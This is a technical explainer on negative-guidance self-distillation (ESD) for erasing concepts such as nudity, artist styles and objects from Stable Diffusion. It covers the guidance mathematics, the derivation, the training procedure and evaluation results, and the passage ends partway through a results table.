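# Negative-guidance self-distillation for erasing concepts from diffusion models

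## How diffusion models use prompts and guidance

Negative-guidance self-distillation fine-tunes a text-to-image generator so that it stops producing a named concept, such as nudity, a painter's style or parachutes. It needs the concept's name but no new images. A frozen copy of the generator serves as the teacher. This copy would normally steer an image toward the concept, so the method reverses the steering signal and trains the new model to output the result. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced the approach as Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Jung et al., 2023) then introduced a similar method, safe self-distillation diffusion (SDD), which trains toward a neutral target instead of a reversed one.

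Both methods work on diffusion models, the family of generators that includes Stable Diffusion, and are hard to follow without knowing roughly how those models turn a prompt into a picture.

### Noise, denoising and the score

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps. Training prepares it for this by running the other way. Take an image x_0, draw Gaussian noise n of the same size, and mix the two:

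x_t = a_t x_0 + σ_t n, where a_t² + σ_t² = 1

The time step t sets the proportions of image and noise, from a nearly clean image at small t to almost pure noise at the largest t. The network receives x_t, the time step and a caption c, and estimates the added noise n. This estimate, ε(x_t, c, t), is the noise prediction, and the training loss is its squared error, ‖n − ε(x_t, c, t)‖².

To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and uses the network to predict the noise. Subtracting that prediction gives an estimate of the clean image, (x_t − σ_t ε)/a_t. The estimate is poor at first, so the sampler moves only a little way toward it, to a slightly lower noise level, and repeats the procedure, typically around 50 times.

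The noise prediction can also be read as a statement about probability, and the derivation of ESD depends on this reading. For a known x_0, the density of x_t is a Gaussian centred on a_t x_0, and the gradient of its logarithm is −(x_t − a_t x_0)/σ_t², which equals −n/σ_t. In practice many different images could lie behind the same x_t. A network that minimises squared error learns to output the average of the noises that could have produced x_t, and averaging the gradient over the same possibilities gives

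∇ log p(x_t | c) ≈ −ε(x_t, c, t)/σ_t

The left-hand side is the score, the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. The noise prediction is therefore the score with its sign flipped and its length rescaled, so subtracting predicted noise moves the image toward more probable ones. It also means that multiplying or dividing probability densities corresponds to adding or subtracting noise predictions, and everything below relies on this. The match is approximate, partly because of ordinary training error and partly because an unconstrained network's output need not be the gradient of any function, as Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*.

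### The parts of Stable Diffusion

Running this procedure on pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) cite 150 to 1,000 GPU-days for training the strongest pixel-based models of the time in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it, and then did all the noising and denoising on the compressed version, called the latent. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight. A 512 × 512 colour image becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four values per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers. Below, x_t is a partly noised latent.

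Generation needs three networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors; Stable Diffusion 1 uses the pretrained encoder from CLIP, an image-and-text model. The denoiser predicts the noise. It is a U-Net, a network that condenses its input and then expands it back to full size, and it is the only one of the three networks that ESD changes. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

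The U-Net takes in the text through cross-attention layers. Each position in the image has a query, and each token of the prompt has a key and a value. The layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. This gives each position a mixture of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. *A-STAR* (2023), which uses the same kind of U-Net as Stable Diffusion, maps these weights over the image and shows that the maps for "cat" and "bird" cover the matching animals.

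Self-attention layers use the same formula but take their queries, keys and values from the image, so each region draws on the other regions and no text enters directly. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars generated from different prompts, only one of which contained the word "car". The self-attention layers contributed to the car's features in both pictures, but the cross-attention layers' contribution depended on the word. Anyone removing a concept must therefore decide which layers to train.

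### Classifier-free guidance

Giving the network a caption is not enough to make it follow the caption closely. An earlier remedy added the gradient of a separate image classifier at each step, which meant training a classifier on noisy images. Ho and Salimans did away with the classifier. They had the diffusion model make two noise predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and then exaggerated the difference. With x_t and t left out for brevity:

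ε_guided = ε(∅) + α(ε(c) − ε(∅))

Here ε(c) is the conditional prediction, and ε(∅) is the unconditional prediction, which the network makes from an empty prompt. The multiple α is the generation guidance scale. At α = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at α = 1 the formula reduces to the conditional prediction. Above 1 it overshoots, moving away from the unconditional prediction and past the conditional one, as the tutorial *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains. The example code from CompVis uses 7.5. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight w, which equals α − 1.)

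The bracketed difference matters most for erasure. When c names the concept to remove,

δ = ε(c) − ε(∅)

is the concept direction. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x_t) is proportional to p(x_t | c)/p(x_t), so −δ/σ_t approximates the gradient of log p(c | x_t). In effect the diffusion model contains a classifier for every concept it can draw, and δ exposes that classifier's gradient. Guidance then aims at a density proportional to p(x_t) · p(c | x_t)^α, which favours images that are unmistakably of c. Gandikota and colleagues also made δ visible. They amplified it tenfold at an intermediate step and passed it through the decoder, and the patterns of the style or object in the prompt showed up in the result.

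Models that follow prompts can also make unconditional predictions if they are trained to do so. Ho and Salimans replaced the condition with a blank in a random fraction of the training examples, so that one network learned both conditional and unconditional prediction. Fractions of 10% and 20% worked about equally well and 50% did worse, which suggests that the unconditional task takes up little of the network's capacity. Using one network was simpler than training two and added no parameters. For the later stages of Stable Diffusion 1, CompVis likewise dropped 10% of the captions. The network has therefore been trained on the empty prompt many times, and its output for that prompt estimates the score of images in general. ESD and SDD both use that estimate to represent what the model does when the prompt doesn't mention the concept.

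Guidance requires two passes through the network at each step, and strong guidance makes the images more alike. In ImageNet experiments at 128 × 128 pixels, Ho and Salimans raised α from 1.3 to 5. This increased the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images with confidence, from about 158 to 421, but the samples became less varied and their colours more saturated.

### Steering away from a concept during generation

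If adding a multiple of δ moves an image toward a concept, subtracting one should move it away. This is useful because text encoders handle negation badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt for a nineteenth-century gentleman "without a mustache", which almost always produces a mustache. Image generators therefore offer a second text box for a negative prompt, where the user can type "a mustache".

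In its barest form negative prompting follows ε(∅) − λδ for some positive λ, which is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. ESD takes this expression as its training target. The usual implementation also has a wanted prompt to serve, and it simply puts the prediction for the unwanted text s in the place of the unconditional one:

ε(s) + α(ε(c) − ε(s))

At α = 7.5, this equals ε(∅) + 7.5(ε(c) − ε(∅)) − 6.5(ε(s) − ε(∅)). The push away from s is nearly as strong as the pull toward c, and it applies to the whole image at every step, even when s would not have appeared.

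Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, wanted a more selective push. Their sampler makes three predictions per step, for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and a fixed text s that lists unwanted content ("hate, harassment, violence" and so on), and combines them as

ε(∅) + α(ε(c) − ε(∅) − γ), with γ = μ(ε(s) − ε(∅))

The weight μ has a separate value for each element of the latent. It is zero wherever the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the one for the unsafe text by more than a threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two, up to a cap. The correction stays off during a warm-up period so that the composition can settle, and Schramowski and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 steps for this. A momentum term then strengthens the correction where successive steps push in the same direction. They offer four settings, from weak to maximum. With nude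 figures, the medium setting tended to produce a bikini and the stronger ones something closer to a dress.

### Measuring removal and damage

Nearly all later work on erasure reports some of the following measures.

- I2P (inappropriate image prompts) is a set of 4,703 real user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from the website Lexica under seven headings, among them violence, self-harm and sexual content.
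- NudeNet is a detector that finds and labels body parts, covered or exposed, in an image.
- Q16 is a classifier for inappropriate images of many kinds, and it tends to flag harmless ones as well.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones through the features of an image-recognition network; lower means closer.
- CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using CLIP's representations of both; higher is better.
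- LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, here usually the images that the original and the edited model make from the same prompt and random seed. It should be high for the erased concept and low for everything else.

I2P is useful because its prompts look innocent. Schramowski and colleagues found that only 1.5% of them were toxic as text, yet NudeNet or Q16 flagged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them. A list of banned words would miss most of these cases. A negative prompt reduced the share of flagged images to 18%. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to 29% at its weakest setting, 19% at medium, 13% at strong and 9% at maximum. The classifiers' false-positive rate is also about 9%, so the maximum setting may have left few inappropriate images. FID on everyday captions rose from 14.4 to 18.8, although participants in a user study judged the steered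 images as good as the originals or better over 60% of the time.

Such numbers are hard to compare across papers. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia as nudity, whereas Gandikota and colleagues counted nine kinds of exposed body part. For unedited Stable Diffusion, Gandikota and colleagues report an FID of 14.5 and a CLIP score of 0.159, while Kim and colleagues report 21.3 and 0.277 on captions from the same COCO collection. Differences of that size are larger than many of the effects that erasure papers describe, so a comparison is meaningful only when one team measured both models in the same way.

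### Why researchers turned to the weights

Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion don't change the network. They add terms to the sampling code, so anyone who has the weights can recover the original model by running the ordinary guidance formula. This mattered in practice because Stable Diffusion's weights and code were public. The first release came with a safety checker that withheld explicit images after generation, but Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily switch it off. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica's own image generator returned pictures that the checker would have blocked. They also acknowledge that someone could reverse the direction of their safety term to build a generator of mainly inappropriate images. Steering at generation time suits a company that runs the sampler on its own servers, but it does little for a model that people download.

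Filtering the training data avoids this weakness, since the model should never learn the concept. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, the developers used a classifier with a strict threshold to remove possibly pornographic images, then trained again from scratch. Gandikota and colleagues report that this took 150,000 GPU-hours, the same figure CompVis gives for version 1. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000 hours on A100 processors, though under a heading that still reads "Stable Diffusion v1". At either figure, few organisations could retrain a model each time somebody found another concept to remove.

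The result was also incomplete. On the I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The drop is hard to attribute to the filter alone, because version 2.0 also had a different text encoder. Users complained that image quality had suffered, and Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 within weeks, according to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022).

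There is also an argument against filtering too thoroughly. Schramowski and colleagues observe that their method works only because the model has learned what inappropriate images look like; a network that has not learned a concept has no useful δ for it. ESD depends on the same knowledge, because it takes the concept direction from a model that can still draw the concept. It then trains a copy whose conditional prediction already includes the reversed guidance. The ordinary sampler therefore steers away from the concept without a separate safety term that a user could delete.

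## How ESD turns reversed guidance into a training target

ESD trains the edited model's conditional prediction for a concept c toward

ε\*(∅) − η(ε\*(c) − ε\*(∅))

Here ε\* is the frozen teacher's noise prediction and η is the negative guidance scale, usually 1. Gandikota and colleagues summarise the method as guidance applied during training instead of generation. They derive the formula from the goal that the model should be less likely to produce an image the more clearly it shows c. Earlier work on combining generative models had already formalised this goal.

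### "A and not B"

Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, worked with models that assign each image a number called its energy. The density is proportional to e^(−E(x)), so a low energy means a probable image. Adding the energies of two concepts multiplies their densities, and the most probable images are then the ones that fit both. To express "c₂ and not c₁", they subtracted a multiple k of the unwanted concept's energy:

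p(x | c₂, not c₁) ∝ p(x | c₂)/p(x | c₁)^k ∝ e^(kE(x | c₁) − E(x | c₂))

They used k = 0.01. In one experiment they trained separate models for the position and colour of an object in a rendered scene. The position model alone put the object in the right place 98% of the time, and the object happened to have the specified colour 20% of the time. When they added the negated colour model, the object had that colour only 10% of the time and was in the right place 87% of the time. With faces, "smiling and not male" produced smiling women.

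The formula must include the wanted concept c₂. Du and colleagues warn that 1/p(x | c₁) alone has no finite integral, and that sampling from it produces chaotic textures. These textures lack c₁ but aren't useful images.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, carried this arithmetic over to the noise predictions of diffusion models. For "c and not s" they sample with

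ε(∅) + w(ε(c) − ε(s))

where w sets the strength. If the empty prompt takes the place of c, this becomes ε(∅) − w(ε(s) − ε(∅)), which is ESD's target with η = w. Liu and colleagues always kept a wanted concept in the formula, since the negation of "dark" could be "bright" or could be random noise. ESD has no wanted concept, and the unconditional prediction has to do that job.

Both teams combined predictions while generating images. Gandikota and colleagues, who name this work as their inspiration, instead used the combined prediction as a training target, so its effect is stored in the model's weights.

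### The derivation

Let p be the density of images under the original model and p_θ the density under the edited one. The goal is

p_θ(x) ∝ p(x)/p(c | x)^η

where p(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that image x deserves the label c. Take two images that the original model produces equally often, one with p(c | x) = 0.9 and the other with 0.01. At η = 1 the edited model should produce the second one 90 times as often as the first, and at η = 3 the factor is 90³, or 729,000.

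The first assumption is already present in this line. The right-hand side must have a finite total, or no constant can turn it into a probability density. Suppose that it does, and call the total Z. Taking logarithms gives

log p_θ(x) = log p(x) − η log p(c | x) − log Z

Bayes' rule says that p(c | x) = p(x | c)p(c)/p(x). Substituting it gives

log p_θ(x) = log p(x) − η[log p(x | c) + log p(c) − log p(x)] − log Z

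This step assumes that the model's conditional and unconditional densities are consistent with one joint distribution. The network learned both from the same captioned images, but its training doesn't guarantee that they are exactly consistent.

Next, take the gradient with respect to the image. Neither p(c) nor Z depends on x, so both disappear, which is fortunate because nobody knows their values:

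∇ log p_θ(x) = ∇ log p(x) − η[∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)]

So far x has been a finished image, but the denoiser works on noisy ones. Gandikota and colleagues apply the same equation at every time step, replacing x with the noisy image x_t. This further assumes that dividing two densities and then adding noise gives the same density as adding noise to both and then dividing, although the results generally differ.

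The last step replaces each score with −ε/σ_t. The factor −1/σ_t appears in every term and cancels, leaving

ε_θ(x_t, t) = ε\*(x_t, t) − η[ε\*(x_t, c, t) − ε\*(x_t, t)]

The substitution assumes that noise predictions are accurate scores. A network's output need not be a gradient, but Liu and colleagues conclude that this is probably harmless, because networks built to output true gradients performed about as well as ordinary ones in earlier work. That evidence concerns ordinary generation, however. ESD multiplies the difference between two predictions by η, which also multiplies any error in that difference.

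The left-hand side is an unconditional prediction, because p_θ(x) involves no prompt. ESD's training rule nevertheless has the conditional prediction there:

ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε\*(x_t, t) − η[ε\*(x_t, c, t) − ε\*(x_t, t)]

*Erasing Undesired Concepts from Diffusion Models*, a set of online research notes that works through the same algebra, points out the switch. The algebra gives no reason for it. The switch changes the goal so that the edited model should follow the density p(x)/p(c | x)^η when prompted with c, and the rule sets no target for any other prompt.

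### An example in two dimensions

A noise prediction in Stable Diffusion 1 consists of 16,384 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that for some latent the frozen teacher predicts (0.2, 0.5) with an empty prompt and (0.6, 0.1) with the concept's name. The concept direction is then

δ = (0.6, 0.1) − (0.2, 0.5) = (0.4, −0.4)

The edited model starts as a copy of the teacher, so before training it also outputs (0.6, 0.1) for the name. The table gives the target for three values of η and the squared distance from this output to each target, which training has to reduce to zero.

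| η | Target | Squared distance at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.32 |
| 1 | (−0.2, 0.9) | 1.28 |
| 3 | (−1.0, 1.7) | 5.12 |

At η = 0 the target is the unconditional prediction, which SDD also uses as its target. At η = 1 it is the reflection of the conditional prediction through the unconditional one. For any η, the target equals ε\*(c) − (1 + η)δ. Subtracting δ once removes what the name contributes, and subtracting the remaining ηδ moves the target further from the conditional prediction. The squared distance between the target and the conditional prediction is (1 + η)²‖δ‖², so it is 16 times as large at η = 3 as at η = 0.

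A sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so the name makes the original model shift the latent by (−0.4, 0.4) relative to an empty prompt, ignoring step size. A model that has learned the η = 1 target shifts it by (0.4, −0.4).

The same numbers show why it matters which prediction the loss changes. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, a comparison of seven erasure methods, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) print the ESD loss with the unconditional prediction on the left. If training moved the unconditional prediction to (−0.2, 0.9) and left the conditional one at (0.6, 0.1), the gap between them would double to (0.8, −0.8). At a generation guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction for the name would then lie 14δ from the original unconditional prediction instead of 7.5δ, so the concept would appear more strongly than before.

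Results for other prompts would also get worse. At α = 7.5, guidance subtracts 6.5 times the unconditional prediction, so shifting that prediction by −δ would push every image 6.5δ toward the concept. In a real network, the conditional and unconditional predictions share weights and would partly move together, but the loss in that form doesn't require this.

Gandikota and colleagues' equation has the conditional prediction on the left, as do the versions in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025), *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) and *CRCE* (2025). The training code confirms that this form is correct, so anyone who runs the code trains the right prediction, even if a later paper prints the equation differently.

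### One training step

Written out in full, the loss is

L(θ) = E‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − (ε\*(x_t, t) − η[ε\*(x_t, c, t) − ε\*(x_t, t)])‖²

where the average runs over time steps and training latents. Training one network to reproduce outputs computed from another is called distillation. *CRCE* classes ESD as self-distillation, since teacher and student start out as the same model.

The formula omits the source of the latents, which Gandikota and colleagues describe in outline. The details are in *train esd class*, a public copy of their training script that someone adapted to erase object classes. One step runs as follows.

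1. Draw random starting noise, and pick one of the sampler's 50 steps at random as the stopping point.
2. Prompt the edited model with the concept's name and run the sampler from the noise to the stopping point, at a generation guidance scale of 3. The result is the training latent x_t, a partly formed picture. The script computes no gradients here.
3. Pick the time step t. The network distinguishes 1,000 time steps, so each of the 50 sampler steps spans 20 of them, and the script draws one of those 20.
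4. Run the frozen teacher on x_t twice, once with the name and once with the empty prompt, and combine the two predictions into the target.
5. Run the edited model on the same x_t with the name, and take the mean squared difference from the target.
6. Update the trainable weights once with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of each weight's update to its recent gradients.

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 1e-5, so the whole edit uses 1,000 latents. They train either the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) or the other layers (ESD-u).

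Generating the latents takes most of the computation. The sampler runs for about 25 steps on average before it stops, and each step takes two passes through the network, for a total of about 50. The comparison with the teacher takes three more. Moon and colleagues measured 106 minutes for a complete ESD run on a single A6000 graphics card. That is a tiny fraction of the computing time needed to retrain the model on filtered images.

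Later papers don't always keep these settings. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x as a baseline with 200 updates per concept at a learning rate of 1e-4, which is a fifth of the original number of updates at ten times the original rate. The latents still come from 50-step sampling at guidance 3, and η is still 1. Two papers that report results for "ESD" may therefore have tested models trained rather differently.

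### Why the latents come from one copy and the target from the other

The edited model generates the latents, so they change as training proceeds. Early on, they look like half-finished pictures of the concept. Later, if the edit is working, they look like whatever the model now draws when given the concept's name. This helps because training corrects the model on the latents it will pass through when a user types that name. The likely drawback is that later training steps include fewer pictures of the concept itself.

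According to a comment in *train esd class*, prompting with the name seemed to work better at this stage than using an empty prompt, but the comment includes no measurements. According to another comment, beside the loss, training toward the unconditional prediction alone "works the best", and 5,000 epochs is worth trying. This is the target in the η = 0 row of the table, which SDD also uses, but the script defaults to η = 1.

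The teacher has to stay frozen for the reversal to last. Suppose the edited model supplied its own targets. Training would come to rest only where its output and its target agree, that is, where

ε_θ(c) = ε_θ(∅) − η(ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(∅))

This rearranges to (1 + η)(ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(∅)) = 0. For any positive η, the two predictions would have to be equal, so there would be no push away from the concept. With a frozen teacher, δ depends only on the latent, the time step and the name, so training doesn't change it.

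### Why no images are needed

Unlike ordinary diffusion training, ESD needs no real images. The edited model produces the latent, and the teacher's two predictions produce the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which describes ESD before proposing another method, lists text descriptions as ESD's only input.

This saves the work of collecting images, and it also avoids having to specify the right response to a prompt that names the concept. A training set for erasure would have to show that response, which is hard to define. *FADE* (2026), which uses the same loss on a video generator, argues that "concept-free" videos would be expensive to make and impossible to define cleanly. Its teacher is a model that has already been through another erasure procedure, so the reversed guidance only has to remove what that procedure left of the concept.

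The concept is specified only as text, so it can be anything the text encoder represents. *train esd class* has presets for a list of artists, a list of harmful content much like the one in Safe Latent Diffusion, and common defects such as "poorly drawn hands", "extra limbs" and "watermark".

The text need not be the concept's usual name either. Gandikota and colleagues trained five ESD-x models on descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, including "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris", and then prompted each model for the tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38 of 100 from the edited models. The effect therefore extends beyond the words used in training, but only partially.

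### What the model learns to subtract

Gandikota and colleagues decoded δ into pictures for the prompts "Van Gogh", "Pablo Picasso", "church" and "garbage truck", at step 10 of a 50-step run. The pictures contain patterns from the named style or object, which gives some idea of what the loss removes. The researchers take this as support for the method, because if δ holds the visible traits of the concept, subtracting it from the unconditional prediction should lead to images without those traits.

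The pictures support the first half of that argument better than the second. They show that δ carries recognisable information about the concept, at least for four prompts at one stage of generation. But the decoder learned to turn the latents of whole images into pixels, so its output for the difference between two noise predictions, multiplied by ten, is only a rough illustration of what δ contains. The pictures also don't show what subtracting δ produces. The unconditional prediction already lacks the name's contribution, so subtracting δ from it adds the opposite of that contribution, and it is not obvious what the opposite of a church would look like.

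The teacher computes δ afresh for every latent, so δ varies even for a single concept. The name "church" might mostly alter the outline of a building in a latent that is turning into a street scene, but it might alter the windows in one that is turning into an interior.

### Erasing a single artwork

The loss doesn't require the latents to come from the model. In a variant for removing one artwork, Gandikota and colleagues add noise to an image of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* up to the chosen time step and use the result as x_t. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. This version does need an image, but only the one to be erased.

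The edited model no longer reproduced *The Starry Night*, while its pictures in Van Gogh's style and its copies of other famous works changed little. As the number of artworks erased at once grew, other artworks that the model had memorised began to change too, as measured by LPIPS, but images that weren't artworks stayed close to the originals.

One possible reason for the narrow effect is that every training latent is a noisy version of the same picture, so the loss doesn't directly constrain predictions for latents that look different. This can't fully protect other pictures, because at high noise levels the latents of all pictures look much alike. The prompt may also matter, since the title of a painting covers far less than the name of its painter. Running ordinary ESD on the title alone, with latents from the model, would help separate the two explanations.

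## Training the cross-attention layers or the rest of the network

The ESD loss specifies what the denoiser should output for the concept's name, but not which weights to train. That choice affects which other images change. Gandikota and colleagues tried two main options. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. ESD-u trains everything except cross-attention, including the self-attention, feed-forward and convolutional layers. The "u" stands for "unconditional layers", meaning layers that receive no text directly. It doesn't refer to the unconditional prediction, since both variants train the conditional prediction toward the same target.

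Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for concepts that users request by name, such as an artist's style, and ESD-u for concepts that appear in images whether or not the prompt names them, such as nudity. Later comparisons on Stable Diffusion mostly support this advice, with one large exception.

### What each set of weights responds to

As *Empty SPACE* (2026) sets out, cross-attention multiplies the embedding of each prompt token by one matrix to get its key and by another to get its value. Call the embedding e and the two matrices W_K and W_V. Suppose one step of plain gradient descent trains W_V on a single token. The step subtracts λ g eᵀ from the matrix, where λ is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the value. The value of any other token, with embedding e′, then changes by

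−λ g (e · e′)

The size of this change depends on the dot product of the two embeddings, which is large if the text encoder represents the two tokens similarly and close to zero if it represents them as unrelated. This rule holds only roughly, because ESD uses Adam instead of plain gradient descent and real prompts have several tokens. Even so, training ESD-x on "Van Gogh" should change the contribution of that name most, related names somewhat, and "bicycle" very little.

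The Eiffel Tower test is consistent with this. Training ESD-x on paraphrases roughly halved how often the tower appeared when the prompt used its proper name. Four of the five paraphrases share no word with the name, so the edit probably spread because their embeddings are similar to the name's. Gandikota and colleagues also erased the proper name and prompted with the paraphrases, and report similar results without giving numbers.

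The same algebra applies to the layers that ESD-u trains, except that the input is a vector h of image features instead of a token embedding. A training step on h changes the output for other features h′ in proportion to h · h′. A half-formed naked figure has much the same features whether the prompt was "nudity" or "the birth of Venus", so the edit should carry over to prompts that never mention the concept, and to images that only look similar. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "Van Gogh" with ESD-u, pictures in the styles of many other painters lost some of his traits. ESD-x mostly confined the change to prompts that named him.

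The division between text and image isn't clean, because a cross-attention layer also has a query matrix, which takes in image features under every prompt. The matrices within the layer also differ in their effects. *MACE* (2024), which introduces a rival erasure method, tested this by erasing 100 celebrities at once, training small additions to the key matrices, the value matrices or both, and then running a celebrity detector on the images. After 50 steps on the keys alone, the detector recognised the erased people in 12.7% of their images and 100 other celebrities in 80.5% of theirs. After 50 steps on the values alone, the figures were 0.8% and 38.7%. Five steps on the values had almost exactly the same effect as 50 on the keys. Keys determine where in the image a word has influence, and values determine what it contributes there, so it makes sense that training the values erases faster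 and damages more. However, the loss in this experiment differs from ESD's, so the numbers may not carry over.

### Why the empty-prompt prediction can move

ESD-x can change the unconditional prediction because cross-attention still operates when the prompt is empty. In the pseudo-code in Kim and colleagues' paper, the text encoder turns the empty string into vectors, and the U-Net processes them like those of any other prompt. They pass through the same W_K and W_V that ESD-x changes.

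One of these vectors is identical for every prompt. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the marker at the start of a prompt has the same embedding whether the prompt is "nudity" or empty. Any change to this marker's key or value therefore affects both predictions. In ESD-u, the connection between the predictions is simpler because the trained layers perform the same operations for every prompt.

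The loss has no term that holds the unconditional prediction in place. This doesn't affect the training targets, which come from the frozen teacher, but when a user generates an image, the edited model supplies both predictions. Suppose that training at η = 1 succeeds perfectly, so that the conditional prediction for the name is ε\*(∅) − δ, and that the unconditional prediction drifts by some amount u. At α = 7.5 the guided prediction for the name is then

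ε\*(∅) − 7.5δ − 6.5u

With no drift (u = 0), guidance pushes the image away from the concept by 7.5δ. If u = −δ/2, the push falls to 4.25δ. If u = −δ, the two predictions are the same, so guidance has no difference to amplify and the push is only δ.

For a prompt that doesn't mention the concept, if the conditional prediction drifts by v and the unconditional prediction by u, the guided prediction changes by 7.5v − 6.5u. If both drift by −δ/2, the guided prediction moves slightly, by δ/2, away from the concept. This side effect is useful for erasing nudity, since it reaches prompts that don't name the concept, but it is interference when erasing Van Gogh's style. If only the unconditional prediction drifts by −δ/2, the guided prediction moves 3.25δ toward the concept, which is undesirable in both cases. Gandikota and colleagues don't report u or v for either variant, so the formula gives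 the possible effects but not how often they occur.

### Artists

The best evidence for ESD-x is a user study. Gandikota and colleagues erased five subjects that people were reportedly imitating with Stable Diffusion: the artists Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They showed 13 participants five genuine works next to another image. Participants rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that that image was by the same artist, and gave about 170 ratings each.

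Genuine works scored only 3.85 on average, so participants were often unsure even about them. The unedited model's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for work by a similar human artist. Erasure with ESD-x lowered the model's score to 1.12. Safe Latent Diffusion, at its medium setting with the artist's name as the unwanted text, lowered it to 2.00, and a negative prompt lowered it to 2.22.

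To measure interference, the researchers also collected ratings of images in one artist's style from models that had erased a different artist, where higher ratings are better. ESD-x scored 2.92, Safe Latent Diffusion 2.50 and negative prompts 2.44, compared with 3.21 for the unedited model. ESD-x therefore lowered ratings by about 0.3 points for artists it was meant to preserve, much less than the 2.1-point drop for artists it was meant to erase.

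Both differences are large and favour ESD-x. But participants judged only likeness to an artist, so a badly damaged picture would also score 1. The example images keep the content of the prompt, which suggests that damage is not the main reason for the low score. The study also left out ESD-u, so the case for training the cross-attention layers rather than the others depends on example images and other people's measurements.

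Gandikota and colleagues then compared images from the original and edited models with LPIPS, for these five subjects and five famous painters.

| Erased style | LPIPS, erased style | LPIPS, other styles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ajin: Demi-Human* | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Andy Warhol | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Rembrandt | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Kelly McKernan | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
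| Tyler Edlin | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Vincent van Gogh | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Kilian Eng | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Pablo Picasso | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Caravaggio | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The erased style changed more than the others in every row, but the average LPIPS was 0.38 for the erased style and 0.21 for the others, so the unwanted change was more than half as large as the intended one. LPIPS doesn't separate changes in composition, such as a moved tree, from the loss of a painter's brushwork. The user study suggests that much of the unwanted change is in composition, because participants still found the other artists fairly recognisable.

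ESD-x is less selective when it has to erase many names. *MACE* erased 100 artists with each variant and measured CLIP scores on prompts that asked for an artist's style. ESD-x lowered the score for the erased artists from 29.6 in the unedited model to 20.9, but it also lowered the score for 100 other artists from 28.9 to 21.2. With ESD-u, the scores were 19.7 for the erased artists and 19.6 for the others. On this evidence, both variants suppress other artists about as much as the erased ones. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* also reports 20.9 for ESD-x on the erased artists, but 28.9 on the others, which would mean almost no interference. The two results conflict even though both papers draw on the same list of artists. Different test prompts might explain the gap.

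The damage is clearer for celebrities. After ESD-x had erased 50 of them, the same paper reports that a detector recognised those 50 in 7.3% of images and 100 other celebrities in 10.4%, down from 89.1% in the unedited model. The styles of 100 artists hardly changed, with CLIP scores of 28.2 against 29.0. Erasing 100 artists instead left the celebrities recognisable in 81.9% of images. So the damage falls mainly on names of the same kind, as expected from the dot-product rule if the text encoder gives celebrities' names similar embeddings. A test on everyday captions can therefore miss most of the damage.

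MACE also reports that, for both variants, images generated with the erased celebrities' names contained a face less often than before erasure. The loss pushes the model away from everything the name contributes to an image, which includes the presence of a person as well as that person's identity.

### Objects

Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase objects. They trained ten models, each with one Imagenette class erased. Imagenette is a set of ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet. They then generated 500 images per class from every model with the prompt "an image of a [class name]" and classified the images with a ResNet-50. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the erased class before and after the edit, and the average drop for the other nine classes in percentage points. Rows are sorted by that average drop, largest first.

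| Erased class | Recognised before → after (%) | Points lost by other classes |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6 → 0.4 | 26.4 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 → 10.4 | 25.9 |
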